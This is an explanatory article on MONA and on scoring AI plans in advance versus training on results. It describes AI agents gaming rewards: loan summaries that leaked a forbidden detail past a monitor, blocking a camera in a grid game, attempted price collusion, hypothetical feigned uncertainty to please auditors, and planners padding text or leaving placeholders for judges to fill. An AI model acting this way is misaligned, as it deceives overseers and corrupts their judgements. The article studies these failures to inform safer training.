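In another setting, Gemini summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was not allowed to use one personal detail about the applicant, and a monitor penalised summaries that revealed this detail. The researchers built the data so that the forbidden detail always indicated the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 and the opposite decision −1, so the best average reward without using the detail was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

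Over five runs, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, which they could do only by using the forbidden detail, yet the monitor rarely detected it. When the researchers changed only that detail in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same.

The researchers also gave the agents' summaries to a copy of Gemini without this training. Early on, the ordinary agents' summaries swayed this copy's decisions too. Later, the agents found a better strategy that depended on making the decision themselves. The early behaviour is closer to the clinic planner's situation because the agent's document influenced a separate decision-maker. Ordinary training reinforced this behaviour by crediting the summary with the reward for the decision, which MONA doesn't do.

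### Looking further ahead in the camera game

In the grid game, where an agent could block a camera and push in a second box, the researchers varied the accuracy of the overseer's approval and the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action.

The agent moved on a four-by-four grid for up to 50 steps. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best strategy for putting only one box in the hole, and based the approval on how well each move fit that strategy. They then added random errors of different sizes.

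The agents did the intended task when approval was accurate and the horizon was one step, but they blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. When approval was less accurate, they needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. Agents trained without approval cheated less than those trained with very inaccurate approval, though they again needed a longer horizon to do the task.

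MONA might have worked only because its agents never tried blocking the camera. To test this, the researchers started some agents with a strategy that always cheated. Training with MONA replaced that strategy with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the behaviour from scratch.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the final rates in data DeepMind had released for neural-network agents in this game. The ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agents never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. This check confirms what the original data contain but doesn't fully repeat the experiment.

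The simulated overseer knew exactly how the agent should play, which a real one wouldn't. Heath replaced it with two simple models trained on recorded games. One predicted how likely a move was to go with the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to go with cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

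Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from these runs whether imperfect approval made the agent safe or was too poor a guide to teach it anything.

There is even less independent evidence on MONA with language models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a different remedy and leaves training over several turns to future work. DeepMind designed its own settings to make multi-step cheating possible, but it didn't always appear. In another experiment with simulated auctions, ordinary agents sometimes tried colluding to keep prices low, but went back to competing. MONA agents also competed, so the experiment couldn't show whether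 MONA prevents collusion.

### Choosing the step size and the horizon

Developers can choose a horizon between MONA's single step and the whole episode. In the *M-step* variant, an action's score includes the rewards over the next M steps and the overseer's approval at the end of those steps. The variant counts these rewards in full and ignores later ones, unlike a discount factor, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

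A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and also makes multi-step hacking more likely. In the clinic example, a horizon of two months would bring back the registration trick, because the planner would again compare 15 minutes with 9. In a version of the camera game where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before the agents cheated. Outside a game, though, developers don't know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

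Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward. *MONA* includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because the route that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

A short-sighted agent can also begin a hack by accident if the preparation scores well. If having nurses register patients also cut the January wait by 8 minutes, that step would have a MONA score of 10, and the planner would propose it for that score alone. In February, delaying registration would earn an immediate reward of 15 minutes, which only strong disapproval from the overseer could outweigh. The DeepMind researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for long-term hacks.

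The size of each step matters as well as the number of steps. MONA gives no protection within a step, so the researchers advise making each step small enough that it can't do unacceptable harm and the overseer can judge it accurately.

Lindner told Filan that an agent has many more ways to trick an overseer in ten steps than in one. With four options at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible ten-step sequences. A long sequence can also take the agent into situations that people don't understand, where they may trust the measured reward more than their own judgement.

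### A whole plan as one step

If the clinic's planner writes a complete plan and the administrator scores it before anyone acts, the plan is a single MONA step. Nobody has measured a waiting time yet, so r₁ is zero and the score consists entirely of the administrator's approval. The manager's decision and the staff's work come after the step, so neither affects the planner's score.

This depends on where the developers end the step. They could wait three months and then reward the plan based on how far waiting times fell. The training would still be formally myopic, because one action would get one reward, but that reward would depend fully on whether the plan was adopted and how it was carried out. For a planner that writes one plan per episode, the protection comes from scoring the plan in advance, not from ignoring later rewards.

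Putting everything into one plan can also turn a multi-step hack into a single step. The planner could move registration to the nurses on page 3 and tell them on page 20 to register patients only when they are free. An agent that makes one proposal a month would need two steps to do this. Because a complete plan does it in one, MONA no longer removes the incentive, and the administrator has to notice the hack herself.

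Unlike someone who sees only the January proposal, she can see both parts of the trick. But a plan with ten measures contains 45 pairs that might interact. If she only checks whether each measure sounds reasonable on its own, she may approve both parts.

The developers could instead have the planner propose one measure at a time, with the administrator scoring each before the clinic carries it out. In February she could consider January's results without changing January's score. A proposal to delay registration would have to win approval by itself, and she would be more likely to see what was wrong with it. Scoring each measure separately would take more of her time, and she might give a useful first measure a low score because she couldn't yet see what it was for.

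## The performance cost of scoring plans in advance

When developers score plans without waiting for results, somebody has to predict the results, and the planner learns to write the plans that person rates most highly. If a clinic's administrator gives a good measure a low score, for example, training makes the planner less likely to propose it again, and the clinic never learns what the measure would have done. Critics say this will make planners much less capable than ones trained on results.

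### How forecasting errors limit a planner

Suppose the planner can write four plans, and the administrator scores each by forecasting how many minutes it will cut from the average wait. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Real cut (minutes) | Her forecast (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out the appointments | 12 | 10 |
| Add an evening session | 6 | 7 |
| Send text reminders | 4 | 5 |
| Let nurses treat minor cases | 14 | 2 |

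Training on her forecasts favours spreading out the appointments, so the clinic gets 12 minutes instead of 14. In general,

performance cost = Q(best plan) − Q(plan with the highest advance score)

where Q is a plan's mean result. If every forecast is within ε minutes of Q, the cost can't exceed 2ε, because she underrates the best plan by at most ε and overrates the winning one by at most ε. Her worst error here is 12 minutes, which could have cost the clinic up to 24. It costs only 2 because she also recognised another good plan. Errors that leave the best plan on top cost nothing, so she could underestimate every plan by five minutes without doing any harm.

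### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *MONA*, its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who first took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. AlphaGo's training had rewarded it for winning, however strange its moves looked. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have given this one a low score, and the DeepMind researchers accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or even impossible to learn.

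Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that experts saw the move as a blunder. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and he thought hard about his reply when he returned. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to grasp the idea behind it once they saw it. Filan guesses that a good amateur would have rated it poorly, but a top professional might have rated it highly.

He thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples. They contradicted what people believed about openings, and they looked bad until a player had followed the game about ten moves further. An overseer who could look that far ahead might have approved many of these openings without seeing the rest of the game, which typically lasts about 200 moves.

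Filan suggested an experiment to measure the performance loss directly. Researchers would train a Go program on the approval of a weaker program, about as good as a strong amateur, and see how much stronger the trained program became than the one overseeing it. Lindner called it a great proposal and said such programs are no longer so hard to train. Filan thought a graduate student could run the experiment.

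Go also suits training on results unusually well, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. But if a clinic's recorded wait falls by 15 minutes under a baffling plan, the plan may be brilliant, or it may just make reception register patients late. The DeepMind researchers warn that people can't always tell which has happened.

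### What an auditor can't see

Byrnes gives three reasons to expect a large loss of performance from Karnofsky's scheme, in which auditors score some of an AI's proposed steps before anyone carries them out. One is that the auditor hasn't been doing the work. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor can't tell unless she knows a lot about the design so far, aerospace engineering and metallurgy.

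Confirming that the question is sensible isn't enough. Training moves the AI towards whatever scores best, so she would have to pick this question out of a thousand or a million similar ones as the only one that helps the project. Byrnes thinks an audit that could do this would come close to redoing the project.

A human employee with the same auditor would do better, because even a lazy one cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss. Byrnes compares the AI to someone who, every time he writes an email, believes the world will end just before he presses "send" and his boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Such a person has no reason to care whether the supplier replies.

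Byrnes also expects the AI to be bad at deciding what it needs to find out. In another of his examples, an AI is developing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for some kinds of laser pulse, and proposes buying the American safety standard for $225. If it doesn't know, the purchase makes sense. But it may have read the answer elsewhere and be claiming uncertainty because auditors like such proposals. The auditor can ask whether she would be uncertain, but she and the AI know different things. Training therefore rewards the AI for seeking information an auditor would expect it to need, which may not be the information it lacks.

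Finally, an AI may understand something that its auditors don't. If they can't follow its reasons for an action, they won't give the action a high score, and the AI won't learn to take it. Byrnes thinks long audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

He thinks the combined cost is so high that a powerful AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant. But he thought the cost might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which weren't good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. His view of the cost, like his argument about motives, assumes an AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. A language model has read so much of what engineers write that it starts with a good idea of what they ask their suppliers, so the auditor doesn't have to teach it that from scratch.

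Shah, a member of the MONA team, described in an online discussion how an agent might recover from an overseer's mistakes. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu. At the next step she can see where the click led, approve going back, and then approve the booking link. The agent wastes a few clicks but still books the table. This works because the mistake is obvious one step later, whereas the value of the question about tempering steel might not be clear for months.

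Byrnes's first two problems should be smaller for a planner that hands over one complete plan. The clinic administrator can read everything that leads up to each measure, and much of the uncertainty is about her own clinic. If the plan begins with a month of logging arrivals, she can check whether the clinic already has those records. But she still can't reward a benefit she doesn't see, such as the 14 minutes saved by letting nurses treat minor cases.

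### Who should predict the consequences

Ngo and Shah disagreed about this cost in 2020. Ngo held that people find it easier to recognise good outcomes than the actions that lead to them. AlphaGo's developers could reward it with a simple program that checked who had won. He thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training AlphaGo to play it.

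Ngo also gave the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give no reward at first, then decide on one when the reply shows whether sending the email was wise. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to decide on the reward straight away. Ngo concluded that she would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

Shah agreed that asking for approval would be a significant handicap if people could write down a reward that captured what they wanted. But somebody has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. If the agent makes the predictions, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good. Shah preferred to have the overseer make them, with help from the agent.

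He also thought that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in a reward. For example, an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would have stopped rewarding the circling, even if she sometimes misjudged how to steer. Ngo replied that a supervisor watching that closely could also correct a faulty reward.

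Shah relied on stronger overseers to train agents that are better than people. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI, and the next AI learns from the combined answers. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge, so the judge and one debater together oversee the other. The overseer can be slow and expensive as long as the agent it trains is fast. The agent could then outperform any unaided person while remaining weaker than its overseer. Shah conceded that he wouldn't expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent were stronger than its overseer.

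Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, since people act mostly on learned habits and rules of thumb. Ngo replied that these wouldn't be enough for tasks that need new strategies. In Ngo's example, a supervisor training an agent to build a rocket would have to know, months ahead, why the agent needed particular nuts and bolts.

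One compromise is to let the supervisor watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one separately, so she doesn't have to predict the outcome. But if the early actions mislead her about the outcome, she will approve of those actions too, and the agent again gains by manipulating her over several steps.

Ngo's argument was about agents that act in the world, and he said it applied less to agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. The clinic's planner falls in between, because its output is only text but its value depends on details that people will carry out.

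### Approving plans better than one's own

The overseer's own ability doesn't strictly limit how well the planner can perform. Suppose the administrator, working alone, would find a measure that cuts 4 minutes in January and another that cuts 4 more in February. She scores each of the planner's January proposals by its immediate effect plus what she would go on to achieve on her own.

| January proposal | Cut in January | What she would cut in February | Score |
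|---|---|---|---|
| The measure she would have chosen | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A better measure she hadn't thought of | 6 | 4 | **10** |
| Groundwork for a method she doesn't know | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The planner learns to propose the better measure. If it finds another 6-minute measure in February, the total is 12 minutes, compared with 8 for the administrator. But if the groundwork would have let the planner cut 15 minutes in February, the planner would have learned to do the groundwork had it been trained on the total. It doesn't learn this from the administrator's score, which counts only the 4 minutes she would have managed herself.

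*MONA* proves a general version of this result. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval instead equals what the best possible strategy would go on to earn, the agent learns that strategy. Real overseers can't forecast rewards this precisely, so the theorems show only that advance scoring doesn't rule out such performance.

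The DeepMind researchers think this way of scoring is probably too restrictive, because people can judge many plans that they couldn't have devised or carried out. They would usually have the overseer estimate how useful an action is, assuming that the agent, not the overseer, will continue the work. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it's a great idea that he would never have had. He expects that his feedback could train an agent to do much better research than he does, and that feedback from stronger researchers could improve the agent further. He doesn't claim that it would match the best agent that training on results could produce. He also assumes that the proposals he admires tend to succeed.

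Earning less reward doesn't always mean doing worse work, either. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but wrote better programs. The same can happen at the clinic if we add plan C, the late registration, to the four plans in the first table. Training on recorded waits then favours plan C, because it cuts the recorded wait by 15 minutes. But it doesn't shorten the real wait, so patients wait 14 minutes longer than they would under the best plan. If the administrator recognises this, training on her forecasts still leaves patients waiting only 2 minutes longer than under the best plan.

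DeepMind's experiments don't show how much scoring plans in advance reduces performance when the measured result is accurate. Lindner acknowledged that the reward was flawed in every setting the team tested, and that they had looked at situations where MONA helps.

### Results that arrive too late

For many plans, training on results isn't practical. The coding agents in DeepMind's experiment trained for about 500 steps. If each step took three months because developers had to measure a clinic's waiting times, 500 steps would take 125 years. Running plans at many clinics at once would provide more results per step, but developers would still have to wait for each step's results before the updated planner could write the next plans.

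This delay was one of Ought's reasons for preferring advance scoring. If AI systems can learn only from results, they will improve fastest at tasks whose results come quickly, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. They will fall behind at tasks such as predicting the long-term effects of vaccines or governing AI. Ought hoped to break long tasks into short ones that people could demonstrate and judge.

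But Ought recognised that training a whole system on a measure nearly always improves its score on that measure. People once built vision and language software from parts designed for particular jobs, but systems trained as a whole replaced it because they worked much better. Ought therefore expected strong pressure to train most systems on overall results.

Developers who can't wait for the final result can use an early one, such as the clinic's waiting times after a week. This measures a real outcome, but it may favour plans that exhaust the staff by the second month. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades would have to include predictions. The dispute about lost performance therefore matters most for shorter plans, where developers can choose between a forecast and the result.

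### The use of MONA since 2025

In January 2025 the DeepMind researchers advised against training the systems of that time with MONA, because they considered the systems too weak and the stakes of their use too low to justify the loss in performance. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so better monitoring should come first. They expected this to change as AI grew more capable, especially if models seemed able to copy themselves and spread. Their advice depended on the weakness of early 2025 agents, so it doesn't settle what developers should do in late 2026.

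Even then, the researchers made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate rare, disguised failures and don't trust a monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their loan experiment, ordinary agents had learned to pass on forbidden information in ways the monitor missed. The researchers therefore advised against full-length training on a monitor's scores unless the developer can accept hidden reasoning.

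No AI company appears to have said publicly that it trains a released model with MONA, or that it tried the method and rejected it. By the time *MONA* appeared in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference in 2025, the core team had moved on to other work. They hoped others would test the method on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat at. Heath extended the camera game, and thinks the main engineering problem is building an overseer that learns enough foresight without bringing back reward hacking.

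When a reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked, Shah declined to speculate in public because he works for one. He did say that he could suggest improvements to every leading lab. He also pointed out that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that serious reward hacking was still uncommon in early 2025.

Examples of scoring a complete written plan in advance are easier to find. Goel and colleagues trained their research planner this way in 2025 and did not need to divide its work into steps.

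Training language models on outcomes over many steps was hard to get working when the MONA team at DeepMind began, which is one reason its experiments with Gemini had only two steps. By 2026, SynPlanResearch-R1 was applying such training to long runs of web searches, and Cursor was training Composer on its interactions with users. These examples don't show how common such training is among the largest models, and companies publish few details. The MONA team withheld parts of its own reinforcement learning procedure as proprietary.

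Cursor noticed Composer's deliberately invalid commands and changed the scoring, much as the DeepMind researchers had recommended for the systems of early 2025. Some safety researchers expect companies to adopt more short-sighted training voluntarily once long-term optimisation causes failures in their products. But companies would respond only to failures they had noticed, and MONA is mainly meant to prevent the ones that go unnoticed.

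## How well advance scores predict results

The performance a planner loses under advance scoring depends on how well the evaluator can tell good plans from bad ones. AI research is convenient for measuring that ability because language models write research plans in minutes and researchers can carry out many of them within a few months.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and they gave the model's ideas higher scores. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how those ideas turned out in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All were new ways of prompting language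 models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy.

Each researcher had three months, spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing who had written the ideas. Four or five reviewers scored each project. The table gives the mean scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

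| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score was a forecast of how well the method would work before execution, and afterwards it reflected how the method had compared with established ones in the experiments. The average effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025.

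After execution, the human ideas had higher average scores on every measure, but the differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. When each of the 181 reviews counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first analysis is safer. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, and much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

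Training depends more on whether the reviewers could rank the AI ideas against each other. If they had overrated every AI idea by the same 1.88 points, subtracting the baseline would have removed the error. But the correlations between scores before and after execution were mostly close to zero.

| Correlation between earlier and later scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
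| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had carried them out. These figures are very rough because they come from only 24 ideas. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one between about −0.25 and 0.54. Differences between executors and between reviewers also add noise to the later scores, which would lower the correlation even if the forecasts were good.

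### What the first reviewers missed

Before the experiments were run, reviewers often wrote that an idea would make a good paper if its experiments succeeded. Reviewers who saw the finished work could tell whether the experiments had succeeded, and they also noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked some of these problems.

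Some of the mistakes were in the plans. One AI idea called for tests on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic grading instead to save time and money. A promised study with native speakers was a major reason one of these ideas scored high on excitement, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking that study. Advance evaluators can easily give credit for a step that nobody will carry out.

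These changes explain only a small part of the drop. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang removed the six ideas from the analysis, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further. Researchers made about three changes per project in both groups, and reviewers rated both groups as equally faithful to the original ideas.

The study measures how well experts forecast, but doesn't compare the two ways of training a planner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and nobody had trained it on either advance scores or result scores for its research ideas, so we can't tell whether training on reviewers' opinions would have widened the gap or training on results would have closed it. The ideas also covered only prompting methods that one person could test in three months.

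### Why the top-scored plan is usually overrated

Even an evaluator who is right on average will usually overrate the plan she scores highest. Imagine 100 plans whose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her score for each plan is its true quality plus a random error with the same spread. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error, so if quality has a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top score about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above the mean. On average, only half of that lead comes from quality, so the top-scoring plan's quality is about 1.8 above the mean. The best of the 100 plans is about 2.5 above the mean on average,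 but the evaluator often picks a fairly good plan that she overrates instead.

| Plans to choose from | Top score | True quality of the top-scored plan | True quality of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The general rule for 100 plans is

true quality of the top-scored plan ≈ 2.5 × r

where r is the correlation between scores and true quality. In this example r is 0.71. If it were 0.17, as for the effectiveness of the AI research ideas, the top-scored plan would be worth only about 0.4.

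The gap between score and quality grows with the number of plans, but choosing from more plans still leads to a better one. If the evaluator's errors are random, they reduce the benefit of choosing but don't make it harmful.

### What training does to the evaluator's errors

Real evaluators make errors in patterns that a planner can learn. Suppose the clinic's planner can try out the new timetable on a past day's appointments, which adds 0.3 to both the plan's quality and its score. The planner can also include a detailed table of guessed costs. The table impresses the administrator and adds 0.5 to the score, but it lowers quality by 0.1 because the staff waste time on the figures.

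If the administrator picks from 100 finished plans, the cost table helps only the plans that include one. Training reinforces the table wherever it appears. It reinforces the table more strongly than the timetable trial, because the update depends only on the score and the table raises the score more. Once every plan has both the table and the trial, the average score has risen by 0.8 and the average quality by 0.2. If the planner then runs out of real improvements but keeps finding new ways to impress her, its scores will keep rising while its plans get worse.

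An evaluator's accuracy before the AI is trained is a poor predictor of her accuracy afterwards. She may have ranked the original plans well because few of them contained anything designed to impress her.

### Planners trained on lists of criteria

Goel and colleagues trained a research planner on scores from a frozen copy of itself, and their results provide some evidence on how far such training can go before the evaluator's errors undermine it. For each published paper, one language model wrote up to three research goals, drafted 15 requirements for a good plan for each goal, and summarised the paper's own solution for the evaluator to consult. A second model cut each list to ten requirements and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine learning set had 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

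The planner received only the goal, while the evaluator also received the requirements, which made judging a plan easier than writing one. The evaluator counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. The score was the share of requirements met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

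To check the scores during training, Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the same plans. Both graders' scores rose until about step 120, after which only the frozen copy's kept rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. On cost and effort, the frozen copy's scores rose while the stronger model's fell. Goel and colleagues used the planner from step 100 for their main results.

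They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans written before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The plans' average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the experts preferred the trained planner on some points but not on others.

| Which plan the experts preferred | Share choosing the trained planner |
|---|---|
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77% |
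| Would lead to better results if carried out | 73% |
| Investigates more thoroughly | 73% |
| Makes it clearer what to do | 44% |
| Is more feasible | 36% |

The experts thought the trained planner's plans would lead to better results, but found them less feasible and slightly less clear. Whether they were right about the results is uncertain, given how reviewers' forecasts fared in the ideation–execution study. The stronger grader also rated the plans less feasible, and anyone carrying out a plan would soon notice unnecessary complexity.

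Training on one subject also raised scores on others. The planner trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from papers in eight quantitative subjects, compared with the untrained model. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned what makes research plans good in general. It might also have learned what language models score highly, since three of them graded the plans. On machine learning goals, where experts had also judged the plans, the three models' majority grade agreed with the experts only modestly, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

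A list of requirements drawn from one paper may also undervalue other good approaches. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the grading, summaries of the papers' own solutions met only 24% of the requirements, while plans from a small trained model met 30%. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to vague summaries that left out important details. Even so, a plan could apparently score higher than a summary of work that had succeeded, though nobody had checked whether the plan itself would succeed.

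### Criteria that appear in the question

A planner can also earn points by repeating what it has been told. One of the goals Goel and colleagues use is to find a "fully automated" way to improve the instructions for software tools, and the first requirement listed for that goal is that the method be fully automated. A planner may get the point by calling its method fully automated, even if it doesn't explain how the automation would work.

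In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether it could infer each requirement from the question alone. It could for 31% of the requirements in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set and 34% in their set covering eight subjects. Some overlap between the question and the requirements is reasonable, because a plan should respect the constraints in the request. But it means that about a third of the possible points are weak evidence of whether the planner had a good idea.

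To reduce the overlap, the PaperGym team wrote each question only from a paper's aims and background, and based the reference answer on the paper's methods and experiments. The share of requirements that the model could infer from the question fell to 3.7%. The requirements also covered experimental design, which other sets had mostly left to general guidelines.

The team trained its planners in two stages. First, a copy of the model that was given the requirements guided the planner word by word. Then the planner was trained by reinforcement learning, using its score on the same requirements. The two stages together raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 33.7 to 38.6 out of 100, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 35.9.

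In another test, a language model compared plans from three versions of a small model. It picked the version trained on PaperGym's data 58% of the time, the version trained on another set of scientific questions 28%, and the untrained version 14%. The other set had more overlap between questions and requirements, at 17%, but it also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the overlap mattered.

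PaperGym used language models for all of these judgements, and the same model wrote the requirements, estimated the overlap and scored the five tests. A planner that had learned some of that model's biases would therefore score higher without being more useful to a scientist.

### Planners that fool the judge

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in training a language model to propose scientific ideas. Another language model judged each proposal by comparing it with the summary of a real paper. The planner learned to leave placeholders where its idea should have been. The judge filled them in while reasoning, found that its own idea matched the paper, and gave the planner full marks. In response, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and had several models discuss each proposal.

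Better judges help but don't fully solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of criteria and had three strong models from other families check the results. Stronger graders were much harder to exploit, but it was still possible. Even with strong grading, judges using the lists preferred the trained model, while judges without lists preferred the original one. The lists left out some important ways an answer could be bad.

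Goel and colleagues' experts, by contrast, still favoured the trained planner when they gave an overall preference without relying on the lists.

### Idea generators trained on executed results

Si, Hashimoto and Yang later worked with others to train the idea generator that drifted towards two simple changes when used to improve the training of a small language model. In the team's other setting, the ideas were for improving a program that teaches a small model mathematics, and the score was the model's accuracy on test problems.

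In the mathematics setting, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best score in each round again showed no clear upward trend. Ideas that failed to run scored 0, and the unmodified program scored 0.48. The average would have risen by the same amount if the share of ideas that ran had grown from 53% to 71% and each of those ideas had scored 0.48, the same as the unmodified program. The researchers tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising repeated ideas and showing the generator earlier results, but saw no clear gains.

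Results of the same kind were much more useful in a search that didn't train the generator. In each round, the researchers showed a language model some earlier ideas with their scores and asked it for variations on the successful ones and for new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search found a version of the mathematics program that scored 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. In the other setting, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

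Part of the difference may come from the models, since the search used stronger ones. But a search also keeps its best idea even when most others fail, whereas training raised the average score and so rewarded ideas that ran reliably. The results of running the ideas may therefore still have been informative, even though training on them worked poorly.

| | Planners trained on advance scores | Idea generator trained on results |
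|---|---|---|
| Gains | Experts preferred the trained planner for 70% of goals | The average idea scored higher, but the best did not |
| Cost of one score | A language model reads a short plan | Up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs in one setting |
| Variety | Output became less random during PaperGym's reinforcement learning | 119 of 128 ideas were versions of two changes |
| Gaming | Padding, restated requirements and placeholders for the judge to fill in | Code that let a model see words it was supposed to predict |

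The problem in the last entry occurred several times while Si, Yang and colleagues developed their system. They fixed it by freezing the evaluation settings and making the small model predict one word at a time. Gaming the result score required changing working code, and the researchers could find and block such changes. It is harder to write a rule against padding or exaggeration.

The comparison of variety isn't fair. Goel and colleagues and Si, Yang and colleagues both trained versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm. But the research planner was trained on thousands of goals, while each idea generator was trained on a single request, repeated many times. If a model can score well by repeating two answers, training does little to encourage others, whether the score comes from results or advance evaluation.

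Having people carry out ideas generally costs much more than running them automatically. With eight GPUs per idea, a single automated round used up to 1,024 GPUs, and all 68 rounds would total at most about 29,000 GPU-hours. Researchers in the ideation–execution study earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project. At that rate, one training round of 128 ideas would cost about $340,000 and take three months.

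### Forecasting experiments

An advance score would lose less performance if evaluators forecast results more accurately than the reviewers in the ideation–execution study did. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of tests. It was right 63.6% of the time in a test of how well it generalised, where guessing would give 50%. In the bell-curve example, the evaluator whose errors were as large as the differences in quality would be right 75% of the time, and its top-scored plan out of 100 would be worth about 1.8. An accuracy of 63.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, which would lower that value to about 1.0.

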